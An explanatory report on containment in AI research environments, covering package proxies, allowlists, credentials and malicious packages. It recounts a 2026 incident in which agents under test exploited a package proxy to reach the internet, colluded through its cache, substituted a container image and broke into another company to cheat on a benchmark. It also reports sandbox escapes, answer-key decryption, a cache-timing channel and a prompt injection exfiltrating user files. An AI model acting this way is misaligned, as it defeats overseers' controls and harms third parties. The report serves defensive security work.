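# Convenience and security in AI research infrastructure: package access, stored credentials and shared cloud services

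## What research environments connect to, and why

AI labs train and test their models in research environments, which are the computers, networks and services they keep for experiments, separate from the systems that serve customers. Each job, whether a training run or a single test, is called a workload. Workloads install software from public repositories, read datasets, send requests to models and save results in cloud storage, using passwords or keys along the way. Without these connections, research would be slow or impossible. But attackers can use the same connections to get in, and programs, including models under test, can use them to get out. Containment means limiting what a workload can reach or damage, whatever it tries to do. It became a public concern in July 2026, when models under test at OpenAI reached the internet through a server meant only to supply software packages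 and then broke into another company's systems.

### The parts of a research environment

A cluster is a group of computers, called nodes, that engineers manage as one. Engineers usually put a program in a container instead of installing it directly on a node. The container packages the program with the files and libraries it depends on, and gives it its own file system, its own processes and usually its own network address. Containers start quickly, and one node can hold many of them, because they share the node's kernel, the core of its operating system. But a flaw in the kernel can give code in one container control of the node and everything else running there. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to break out of, but it takes more memory and starts more slowly.

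Kubernetes is open-source software that decides which node each container runs on, starts it, and restarts it after a crash. Someone with full administrator rights over Kubernetes can start a container anywhere in the cluster with whatever privileges they choose, which gives them control of the cluster.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and publishes tools for building sandboxes. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model may use, host isolation keeps code from breaking into the machine underneath, and network isolation controls which other systems the code can contact. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another. For example, Hawk, a platform on which the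 nonprofit METR runs tests of AI models, closes the network by default unless the test's author opens it. But METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* warns that containers that a test's author defines may share the kernel of the machine they run on, unless someone chooses a stronger option.

The network boundary is the set of rules about which traffic may enter or leave an environment. Traffic that leaves is called egress. The cautious approach is to block all egress by default and keep an allowlist of the destinations a workload may contact.

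Most services require a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves who is making the request. On a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, a program acts under a cloud identity, which is an account or role that determines what the program may read, change or create. Security engineers aim for least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the permissions its task needs.

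### One test from start to finish

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line, can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks are built from real flaws in ordinary programs, in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw, and must use them to run its own code on a separate target. The target holds a secret string, called the flag, that only a successful attack should be able to reach.

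Hawk is convenient for following such a test because its documentation is public and it runs tests written in Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI that government testers and research groups both use. METR's *Architecture* describes the steps. A researcher writes a configuration file that names the test and the model, and submits it from a laptop. Hawk's server checks the researcher's login and has Kubernetes start a container for the runner, the program that conducts the test. The job gets its own set of keys, its own network policy and a link to a cloud identity. The runner first installs the sandbox plug-in, then the packages that hold the task and the code for driving the model, so the test needs access to package repositories before the model has done anything.

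A research environment also needs data. Each item in an Inspect test can include files, which the framework copies into the sandbox. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, these files can be in remote storage such as an Amazon S3 bucket. The sandbox starts from a container image, a stored copy of a container's contents, which usually comes over the network from a registry. A task like those in *ExploitGym* needs at least two containers, one for the agent to work in and one for the target.

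The model does not run in the sandbox. The runner sends it the task through a server called Middleman, which, according to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*, checks the job's credentials and forwards the request to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another provider. The model replies with a command, and the runner executes it in the sandbox and returns the output. This repeats until the model finishes or time runs out. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 375 such calls per task under a two-hour limit. The model API is the only connection a test cannot run without. The agent may also want packages to build or analyse software, and in one of Hawk's sample configurations the allowlist consists of the two hosts that serve Python's public package repository.

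After the agent submits a string, a grading program compares it with the real flag. *ExploitGym* adds a second agent, which reads the full record of the attempt and decides whether the first agent used the intended flaw or found a shortcut, so grading requires model calls too. In other tests the grader is a container that holds hidden answers, and METR tells test authors to give that container no network access.

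Throughout the run, the runner writes logs to S3 storage. A service that METR calls the token broker exchanges the researcher's login token for short-lived Amazon credentials that give access only to this test's folder, so the runner holds no permanent key. Other programs then copy the results into a database, where the researcher can browse them.

METR trusts the runner but not the sandbox, which has neither a model key nor the address of the model gateway. The runner has open egress because it needs to reach the gateway and install packages. It needs the package repositories only at the beginning, but the rule allowing open egress applies for the whole run. Output from the sandbox also goes back to Inspect's own code outside it, and UK AISI expects that sandboxed agents may one day try to attack that code through the output.

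### What OpenAI's researchers could reach

Hawk has few users compared with a large lab, where thousands of workloads with different needs run side by side. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the lab handled this in June 2024, when models were far weaker at hacking than they are now. The research clusters ran on Kubernetes in Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI blocked outbound connections except to approved destinations, kept credentials in a key management service, and granted access to sensitive resources only for limited periods. Nobody could open storage that held model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without approval from several people.

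In its threat model, OpenAI named unreleased model weights as the asset it most wanted to protect, but it also wrote that researchers must have enough access to the infrastructure "in order to be productive and efficient". In a section on flexibility, it called exceptions vital in some cases, provided that other controls compensated for them. The threats it described were theft and compromise, including through staff accounts. It did not list models in training or under test as possible attackers, although it ran some higher-risk tasks under gVisor, software that sits between a container and the node's kernel.

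To keep the allowlist short, OpenAI made extensive use of private links, which connect an environment to a cloud service without crossing the public internet. Services reached this way don't need to be on a list of internet destinations, so a short allowlist is weak evidence that a workload has few connections. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI included private network links among the indirect paths it was now restricting.

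By 2026 OpenAI's research workloads were running on an internal system called container-as-a-service, or CaaS. It gave each run its own container, with a command shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, and it controlled the network separately from the container. A workload's access depended on its configuration. OpenAI meant some workloads to have no internet or tools, while others got limited browsing or package installation because their tasks required it.

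CaaS got software packages from internal mirrors, including Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory served as a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from public repositories for workloads and keeps copies. OpenAI says it used this arrangement because it reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable. A service called WebCache fetched web content under central rules.

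OpenAI was concerned about uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. It says it balanced security against utility based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Given that understanding, the design was reasonable, and it was safer than letting every container contact public repositories. A workload that needed only packages got them through a server with internet access instead of connecting to the internet itself. Many workloads shared that server, often using the same credential.

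### Why connections accumulate

A connection usually starts because one workload needs it. For example, a test fails because a library is missing, an engineer opens a path to a package server, and the test runs. Another team then starts relying on the same path. A year later, nobody is sure which jobs depend on it, and closing it might break someone else's experiment. This example is a composite, but the tools make such situations easy to create, and the labs' recent efforts to close connections help explain why so few people try to close them.

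Some of these connections result from defaults. When a researcher gives Inspect no network settings, it generates a configuration that cuts the sandbox off from the network. A custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, and the underlying container tool, Docker Compose, connects containers to the internet by default. So a researcher who writes a configuration file only to raise a memory limit also gives the agent internet access, unless they add the line that blocks it. UK AISI warns users about this. On Hawk, if a test's author gives one container internet access, the others in the same sandbox get it too, except any that the author has explicitly cut off.

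Research environments also gain connections through drift, as small changes accumulate. OpenAI wrote after the incident that security gaps often come from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks", or from someone who changes a system without knowing that it matters for security.

Shared identities make a connection hard to remove. When many workloads use one identity or credential, a permission that an engineer adds for one applies to all of them, and removing it can disrupt them all. Kubernetes' *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* gives two sandboxes separate identities instead. A network rule lets one copy code from GitHub, and the other's attempt fails until an administrator adds a rule for it. An administrator can therefore withdraw one workload's access without affecting the others.

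OpenAI saw how large that disruption could be in the summer of 2026, when it blocked Artifactory for its research containers and then removed it from the service altogether. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It restored a narrower path for running code fairly quickly, and staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, a significant number were still waiting to resume.

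Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began a company-wide hardening effort in April 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company retired shared internal services and old configurations, and set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Where necessary, the effort took precedence over other work, including research. An engineer who wonders whether anyone still uses an old route usually has no such backing. OpenAI had described the same blocking default two years before its own models got out, so the default offers less protection than it seems to. Much depends on what the exceptions give access to.

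### Four threats

The oldest worry is an outside attacker who wants model weights or other secrets and has to find a way in. Insiders already have valid access. Some abuse it and others have their accounts taken over, which is why OpenAI's 2024 design required several people to approve access to weights. Malicious packages are a third danger. An attacker publishes harmful code in a public repository, and when a workload installs it, the code runs with that workload's permissions. In a statement of its approach to security for partnerships with governments, OpenAI lists insider threats, the supply chain (the outside software and hardware a company relies on) and advanced cyber risks.

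The model itself is the newest addition, and it can cause harm without hostile intent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's version history for answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were taking to decrypt its answer key. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

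A model under test also has advantages over an outside attacker, because it starts inside the environment and its task is to run commands there. Anthropic adds that tests of hacking skill reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, a model is likely to find a weakness that one attempt in five thousand would uncover.

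Some precautions work against all four threats. If a credential never enters a sandbox, no careless user, model or intruder can steal it from there. Such precautions reduce the blast radius, meaning how much damage can follow if someone takes over one component, but they do not determine how likely a takeover is. Both matter for a service that many workloads share, because its blast radius includes whatever it can reach on their behalf.

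### Transitive access

Transitive access is the access a workload gains through a service it can reach, beyond what it can reach directly. For example, network rules may allow a workload to contact only a proxy, while allowing the proxy to contact the internet. An engineer who tries to open a web page directly from the workload gets an error and may conclude that the workload is offline. But the workload can still fetch or send data over the internet through any request that the proxy carries out for it.

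On a diagram with an arrow for each permitted connection, direct access covers everything one arrow away from the workload, and transitive access covers everything further along the arrows. Following the arrows gives an upper limit on what the workload can reach, because a service normally passes on only some requests. How much the workload can actually reach depends on the service's rules, software flaws and credentials. Two workloads that can write to the same proxy may also be able to leave messages for each other, though no arrow runs between them.

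In *CyberBinGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can turn software patches into working attacks, the agent's containers join one internal network to reach the target and another to reach a proxy. Only the proxy also connects to an outside network, and it restricts what passes through, so the test's isolation from the internet depends on the proxy and its settings.

Engineers can restrict which requests a proxy lets through. Under Hawk's strict setting, an ordinary allowlist entry permits little more than requests that read from a site, with at most one byte of content attached. METR notes that this does not limit the data that can leave in a request's address or headers. Anthropic ran into a related problem in Claude Cowork, an office assistant that works in a virtual machine on a customer's computer. Its allowlist had to include Anthropic's own API because the product cannot function without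 it. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a file could induce Claude to upload the user's other files through that API to an attacker's Anthropic account. The traffic passed because the API was on the allowlist. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain is better understood as granting access to every function reachable through it.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on *ExploitGym*, with some safeguards off and no direct internet access. From 8 July agents exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in the Artifactory package proxy and reached the internet. They collected exposed credentials and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, looking for ways to cheat on the test. According to METR's *Brief independent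 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used a message board on the proxy, and about 700 joined the attack. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but Hugging Face did not know whose it was. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and made this public on 21 July.

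## Package access: how a proxy works and how it can become a way out

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents used both functions of the company's package proxy, Artifactory, in ways nobody had planned. They reached the internet through its file fetching and used its store of copies as a message board.

### Installing a package, step by step

Programmers add software libraries with an installer, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript. By default the installer contacts the public repository for its language. On a cluster with a package proxy, a setting in the container directs the installer to the proxy's internal address instead. The user or agent runs the same command either way.

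The installer sends the proxy a package name and a credential, and the proxy checks whether the credential permits reading. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026), a programmer outside OpenAI, had ChatGPT examine the container in which it runs code. The container could not open outbound connections. Its settings pointed pip and npm to an internal OpenAI server, using a login called "reader", and the name of its network mode suggested that it allowed only packages. This container belonged to the consumer product, but OpenAI's research containers relied on the same kind of arrangement.

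The proxy then checks its cache, the store of copies it already holds. JFrog's *How Remote Repositories Work* gives an example with two developers. One asks for a library that is not in the cache, so Artifactory downloads it from the public repository, saves it and passes it on. When a colleague needs the same library, Artifactory serves the saved copy. The proxy downloads from the public repository under its own network permissions, not the workload's, and supplies its own login if the repository requires one.

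Artifactory is therefore a proxy rather than a mirror, as JFrog's *Remote Repositories* explains. A mirror copies packages in advance, while a proxy starts empty and stores only what somebody has requested. Artifactory keeps its copies indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit, since a released version of a package normally never changes. Lists of available versions do change, so Artifactory checks for newer lists at intervals. If a requested package does not exist, Artifactory continues to report it as missing for half an hour before checking the public repository again.

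One install usually repeats these steps many times because libraries depend on other libraries. When Willison asked ChatGPT to install a fun JavaScript package, it chose one that draws a talking cow, and npm added 41 packages in two seconds.

That speed is a large part of the appeal. In *Use Artifactory Remote Repositories*, JFrog promises significantly shorter running times for jobs that repeatedly need the same packages. AI testing is a good example, since a benchmark may start thousands of containers that all install the same libraries. If a public repository fails, the copies the proxy already holds remain available. Workloads need only one internal address instead of an internet connection each, and administrators get a single place to log requests and filter them by name. By default, Artifactory's filter lets everything through.

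The tradeoff is that every workload depends on one server. When the package server behind ChatGPT's containers began returning errors, a user wrote in a forum post, *Package installation broken in ChatGPT containers*, that the failure blocked a lot of development tasks. In early July, the volume of activity from OpenAI's own agents took down its research instance.

### Fetching on a caller's behalf

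According to OpenAI, Artifactory had internet access only to download and install packages. But that limit depended on Artifactory's own code. The software-tools company GitLab points out in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) that the server could reach the whole internet, so anyone controlling it could too.

Agents did not need full control of Artifactory. They found flaws that made it contact an address the caller chose and return the reply, which is called server-side request forgery. A firewall lets this traffic out because it comes from the package server, which has permission to connect.

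One early attempt came in May, during a training run, on a task unrelated to hacking tests. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that its container could not reach, though OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. Artifactory was one of the agent's few tools, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material. The attempt failed, but other agents succeeded before the end of the month.

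In July, an agent taking the *ExploitGym* test gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, the package server. The block on direct egress worked even after the agent had escaped its sandbox, but it could not contain the agent while the package server was within reach.

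By then OpenAI had already rebuilt Artifactory once, after discovering that agents had taken administrator rights over it. Engineers had also closed the vulnerable routes, removed the credential that many workloads shared, and restricted the types of request that agents could send. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but less than two days after it came online, an agent used it to open a public bug tracker.

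GitLab recommends enforcing the limit outside the proxy's code, by letting the server connect only to the registries it serves. Under that rule, the request for the bug tracker would have failed. The protection would still be incomplete because anyone can publish to a public registry. Later in July, agents uploaded a harmful Ruby package to an account on a public storage platform and had Artifactory fetch it. A flaw in how Artifactory processed the package let them run their code on the server. The agents uploaded the package using internet access they already had, so a stricter rule might have stopped them earlier, but it would not have stopped an outside attacker from publishing the same package.

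GitLab also advises blocking every route that package installers don't need. Installers download files, so they don't need the route that renews expiring logins, which OpenAI's agents used in June to turn ordinary access into administrator rights. (GitLab describes this flaw as part of the July escape, but OpenAI dates it to June and attributes the July escape to a different flaw. The advice is sound in either case.) GitLab also thinks misuse should be easy to spot, because package traffic is monotonous, with short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed. Finally, it tells engineers to treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

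### A cache that many workloads share

The agents in OpenAI's tests were meant to be isolated from one another, but they shared an Artifactory instance, and METR says Artifactory does not isolate the activity of different users. Agents could therefore detect one another before any of them had sent a message, by looking through the cache to see what others had fetched. In METR's paraphrase, one agent noted that the cache contained the paths other users had fetched, and that this was important.

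In May, an agent that needed a protein database file wrote a note into Artifactory asking anyone who had it to upload it. Other agents found the note and left their own. According to OpenAI, the agents used the credentials it had given them for installing packages and did not exploit any flaw.

After the rebuild in July, agents wrote messages in a different place, by creating directories in the cache and putting the text in the directory names. METR found that this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They addressed messages to one another by name and developed conventions for sharing files and settling conflicts between their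 plans.

It is hard to make a caching proxy read-only for the workloads that use it. According to JFrog's manual, users cannot deploy a new package into this kind of repository, but the server still stores something the first time anyone requests a package. Other users can look at the cache, whose contents depend on these requests. Even if engineers prevent workloads from creating directories, a workload may be able to learn whether another has already requested a certain package. Two agents that had agreed on a code could use this as a very narrow communication channel.

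The message board also made Artifactory's flaws more damaging, because all the agents could use what one of them discovered. In late June agents used the board to share the technique for making Artifactory send outside requests, and in July one agent posted 14 exposed Hugging Face logins. METR concluded that agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group. Most of this activity came from agents that were stuck. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved.

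Agents also tampered with the copies. Artifactory also stores container images, and on 9 July an agent began trying to make it save the agent's own image under a trusted image's name. It succeeded, so any test that then requested the trusted image could have received and run the substitute. The agent was trying to plant code in the target it had to break into. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had fetched the image.

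Material in a shared store also remains after the workload that put it there ends, so stopping an agent's container does not remove it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found code and key material that earlier agents had left in the cache and used them to regain administrator rights. Responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

An administrator can turn off a proxy's fetching and storage separately. In Artifactory's offline mode, the server provides only copies it already has. With local storage turned off, it streams each file to the workload and keeps nothing. Google Cloud's package service also offers a mode without storage, for customers whose policies forbid caching or who need a full audit trail at the source. Offline mode would have closed the proxy's route to the internet but left the message board open. Turning off storage would have removed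 many of the places to leave messages, but not the internet route. Both settings are inside the proxy, so an agent with administrator rights might be able to change them back. That is one reason OpenAI now uses separate firewalls, with controls meant to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

### JFrog's account and its fixes

OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog. According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the company treated them as urgent and released a fix for every customer. JFrog updated its own cloud servers, but customers who host Artifactory themselves, as OpenAI did, had to install the new version. JFrog writes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, and argues that the speed of fixes is now the most important factor in security.

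The version JFrog released on 27 July fixed several flaws that together could lead to a critical attack if a server allowed anonymous access, meaning requests without a login. JFrog stresses in *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* that this option is off by default and advises against using it in production. OpenAI has mentioned parts of its cache that could be read anonymously, which suggests that its server had allowed some anonymous access, though OpenAI has not said so directly.

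JFrog published 13 security advisories that day. Four described ways to make Artifactory send requests to addresses it should not contact, and JFrog rated all four medium severity. That rating is probably fair for an ordinary company, whose programmers already have internet access and gain little from using the server's. In a closed research environment, such a flaw can defeat the whole network boundary, so a lab that patches in order of published severity could fix its most important flaw last.

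JFrog released more fixes in August, including one for another medium-severity flaw, which had let an agent substitute a container image. In September it changed Artifactory so that by default the server no longer accepts plugins over the network. Plugins extend what the server can do, and OpenAI's agents had used them to run commands on it after gaining administrator rights. Some of the changes made Artifactory less convenient to use. For example, the July version tightened controls on outside addresses for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems, so some legitimate downloads could fail until an administrator approved the address.

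JFrog published 43 advisories between 27 July and 28 August, compared with eight in all of 2024. The increase is probably due more to people and models searching harder for flaws than to a decline in the software. The last advisory described a critical flaw that might have let anyone who could reach a server in its default configuration gain administrator rights without logging in. The July version was among those affected. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) noted reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

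JFrog's emphasis on speed addresses only part of what went wrong. OpenAI rebuilt its server quickly in early July, and agents got out through a different flaw. The message board in May did not depend on a flaw, so no patch would have closed it. JFrog acknowledges something close to this, writing that agents can use an upload credential left behind as shared memory and that engineers should assume agents will find and use any resource within reach. METR's finding is more worrying for anyone running a shared proxy, because the July message board required only permission to install packages.

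### What an allowlist entry grants

An allowlist can fail without a break-in, as it did when Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account. According to Anthropic, the attacker had hidden an API key alongside instructions in a file. The proxy enforcing the allowlist checked the request's destination but not which account would receive the files.

Anthropic now prefers to call the allowlist a "capability grant" instead of a filter on destinations. To fix the flaw, it placed another proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to its API only if they carry the machine's own session token, so the attacker's key no longer works from there. The new proxy also blocks options that would make the API fetch outside content, the kind of function OpenAI's agents abused in Artifactory. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork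 request from any other customer's. In its experience, widely used isolation software held up, and the weak part was the allowlist proxy that Anthropic had written itself.

Another example occurred in OpenAI's research environment in May and involved its WebCache service, which some workloads could use to reach Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, and it also lets users run small web applications. Agents found login tokens that other people had exposed on the internet and used them to set up an application that relayed web requests. One agent then ran a Google search through it. A site that a workload needs for reading can become a general route to the internet if it also runs users' programs.

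GitLab goes further than Anthropic, arguing that an allowlist lets a workload reach whatever can be reached from any destination it can take over. Anthropic's point covers a destination's intended functions, and GitLab's adds whatever a break-in opens up. Both points apply to an allowlist entry that covers only a package proxy. OpenAI's workloads needed Artifactory for downloads, but the server also let them browse the cache and renew logins. It supported the formats of dozens of package systems, each with its own rules for fetching files.

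Workloads rarely need most of those formats. In the container Willison examined, the settings included addresses for Rust packages and Docker images, although neither Rust nor Docker was installed. One of the flaws JFrog fixed in July was in Artifactory's handling of Rust packages, and it let a user with read permission make the server request unintended addresses. There is no evidence that agents used this flaw, but turning off unused formats would have left administrators with fewer such flaws to worry about.

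### Six ways to supply packages

A lab can get software to its workloads in other ways, and most labs will use several. The table compares the main ones. The times are rough estimates, based on the steps each method involves, for a package the lab has never used before.

| Method | What research can do | Time to get a new package | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct internet access | Install anything, read documentation and download data | Seconds | The workload can contact, attack or send data to any site |
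| Allowlist of public repositories | Install anything the listed repositories offer | Seconds if the repository is on the list, otherwise however long approval takes | The workload can use every function of each listed site |
| Caching proxy | Install anything from the repositories the proxy serves, and reuse stored copies during outages | Seconds, with a short extra wait for the first download | A flaw in the proxy can give workloads its internet access, and a shared cache can carry messages or altered files |
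| Curated one-way mirror | Install packages that staff or an automated process have brought in | Minutes if the checks are automatic, hours or days if people review each package | A harmful package may pass review, and workloads may still misuse the shared server |
| Prebuilt images | Do any work whose software needs are known in advance | Minutes to hours, to rebuild the image and restart the job | The image may contain harmful software, or someone may replace it in the registry |
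| No package access | Use the software already in the environment or write what is missing | Not available during the run | The workload may escape its sandbox or misuse its other connections, such as the model API |

The strongest case against OpenAI's choice came from Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, who told The Stack that a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for supplying software. In Keirstead's view, agents should send requests to people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would put the packages in a location that the sandboxed agents can only read. This design is clearly safer for high-risk tests because it avoids the properties that failed at OpenAI. A workload's request no longer triggers a download, and workloads cannot write to the store.

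Requiring approval for each package would slow a lot of ordinary research, though. An operator who approved the talking-cow program would also have to approve its dependencies, and large projects have far more of them. Whoever handles the requests could approve everything, which would bring back much of the old risk and still be slower. If the handler is an agent, it has to read text written by the agent it is helping to contain, and that text could include instructions meant to mislead it.

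A mirror can run on the same software as a caching proxy. *Agent Sandboxing*, by OpenHands, a company that makes tools for coding agents, recommends an internal registry that holds only the packages a lab needs and has no outbound path, and names Artifactory as one option. The safety comes from restricting who can add packages and what the server can connect to. A lab that already has a caching proxy could fill it with the packages its researchers use most, switch it to offline mode and block its outbound traffic at the firewall. Researchers would notice the difference only when they needed a package that wasn't in the cache. The cache would still be shared, so the lab would also need to stop workloads from creating directories in it, or give each group of workloads its own copy.

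Prebuilt images suit tests with fixed tasks, because whoever writes a test knows most of what it needs. OpenAI's hosted service for agents does something similar, preparing packages and files before the agent starts. Customers can add a check that stops the run from starting if something is missing. This saves time and also helps with containment. The spreadsheet agent in May started probing Artifactory after finding that it could not get the files its task required. A model has no such reason to look for a way around the barrier if the run fails at the start.

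In August 2026, Anthropic published the practices it follows, and asks outside testers to follow, when testing hacking ability. They call for a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model's API, with the keys kept out of the sandbox, and testers should verify the setup before every evaluation. This setup excludes a package proxy, so the necessary software has to be in the sandbox already.

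OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Under the rules it set after the incident, high-risk workloads cannot have direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached web service for particular tasks. Other research workloads can get live web content only case by case. In October it announced that it would train its most advanced models without internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored web pages so that agents could still practise browsing.

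Without a package proxy or a live connection, the remaining risk lies in the sandbox and its settings. OpenAI sent agents to attack the new setup, and they found flaws that let them escape from the virtual machines. They also found a way to communicate by manipulating data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load, much as agents had earlier communicated through a shared package cache. OpenAI says that it fixed the flaws and added monitoring for attempts to collaborate. Configuration mistakes are harder to rule out. OpenAI has disclosed that on 20 September, two months after it had begun closing its research network, one of its advanced models exploited a wrong setting and reached the internet.

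## Malicious packages arriving from public repositories

A package proxy also brings code in, and it passes on a malicious package like any other unless someone has configured it to block that version.

Installing a package means running a stranger's code with the permissions of whoever installs it. The code may run during installation or when a program loads the package, and it can read credentials stored where it runs. On a developer's laptop, these may include keys to private source code. In a research cluster, they may include a cloud identity, a Kubernetes token and access to a folder of training data.

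Anyone can publish a package, and a Claude model did so during one test. PyPI, Python's public repository, receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Most malware there arrives as a new package, sometimes with a name similar to a popular package's. Attackers can also register package names that AI models make up, which is a risk for agents that install their own software. In two large attacks in 2026, attackers instead put malware into packages that many people already used.

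### Why machine learning projects are exposed

A researcher who installs a few libraries also installs the many packages they depend on. *PyPitfall* (2025) mapped the dependencies of 378,573 Python packages and found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and about 130 indirect ones per package, counting repeated packages each time they appeared.

LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library and gateway, lets programs use models from many companies through one interface. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. After the attack in March, Daniel Hnyk counted 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM. Summarizing the count, Willison (2026) reported that 88% of them would have allowed a malicious version to be installed.

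AI tools also change quickly. When a company releases a model, researchers want the library version that supports it, often the same day. Early adoption is common outside AI too. In a survey cited in Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), half of the organisations had used at least one package within a day of its release.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases its software, ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying a version, and attackers had already compromised Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which also held long-lived publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, believe the compromised scanner read those credentials. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions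 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub never changed, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure deserves more weight because PyPI runs the repository. It counted over 119,000 downloads in that time, or about 780 a minute, compared with a usual rate of around 1,700 a minute for all LiteLLM versions. PyPI inferred that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever release was newest.

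One of the two versions ran its malware every time Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. It searched for cloud keys, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that if the malware found a Kubernetes token, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and start a privileged container on each node. In a research cluster where that token had broad permissions, one researcher's installation could have exposed everyone's work.

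FutureSearch, a company that uses AI for research, received the package through a plugin for Cursor, an AI code editor. The company noticed because a bug made the malware keep launching copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the malware would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials for PyPI, GitHub and Docker, among others, and published no new version until 30 March. It told users to treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen. A lab with a caching proxy would also have had to delete its cached copy of the malicious version, because a proxy can keep serving a version after PyPI removes it.

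### Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026

The May campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, began with TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. traeai's *Postmortem* (2026), a copy of the account by TanStack's Tanner Linsley, describes the attack. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated job built it before anyone had approved it. The attacker used that job to put altered files in a cache that TanStack's release job also used, then withdrew the proposal. Hours later, when a maintainer accepted someone else's harmless change, the release job loaded those files. The malware took the job's short-lived publishing token and, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

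As with OpenAI's package proxy, the problem was a cache shared by jobs that deserved different levels of trust. PyPI recommends replacing long-lived publishing passwords with short-lived tokens issued to the release job, and LiteLLM was adopting this defence after its own incident. Such tokens are much harder to steal and reuse later, but the attack showed that they don't help when the malware is running inside the release job.

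An outside researcher reported the packages within about half an hour, but they stayed installable for hours because npm, the JavaScript repository, doesn't let maintainers delete packages that others depend on. TanStack could only mark the versions as deprecated and ask npm to remove them.

The malware collected the same kinds of credentials as the LiteLLM attack and published infected versions of any packages the victim maintained. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that by 12 May the campaign had spread to at least 169 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral, though counts varied between the firms tracking it.

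The campaign also reached two OpenAI employees' computers, which were on the corporate network, not the research clusters. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from source code repositories the two employees could open. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached user data or altered its software. But the repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace both the certificates and the credentials. Mac users had until 12 June to update their OpenAI apps.

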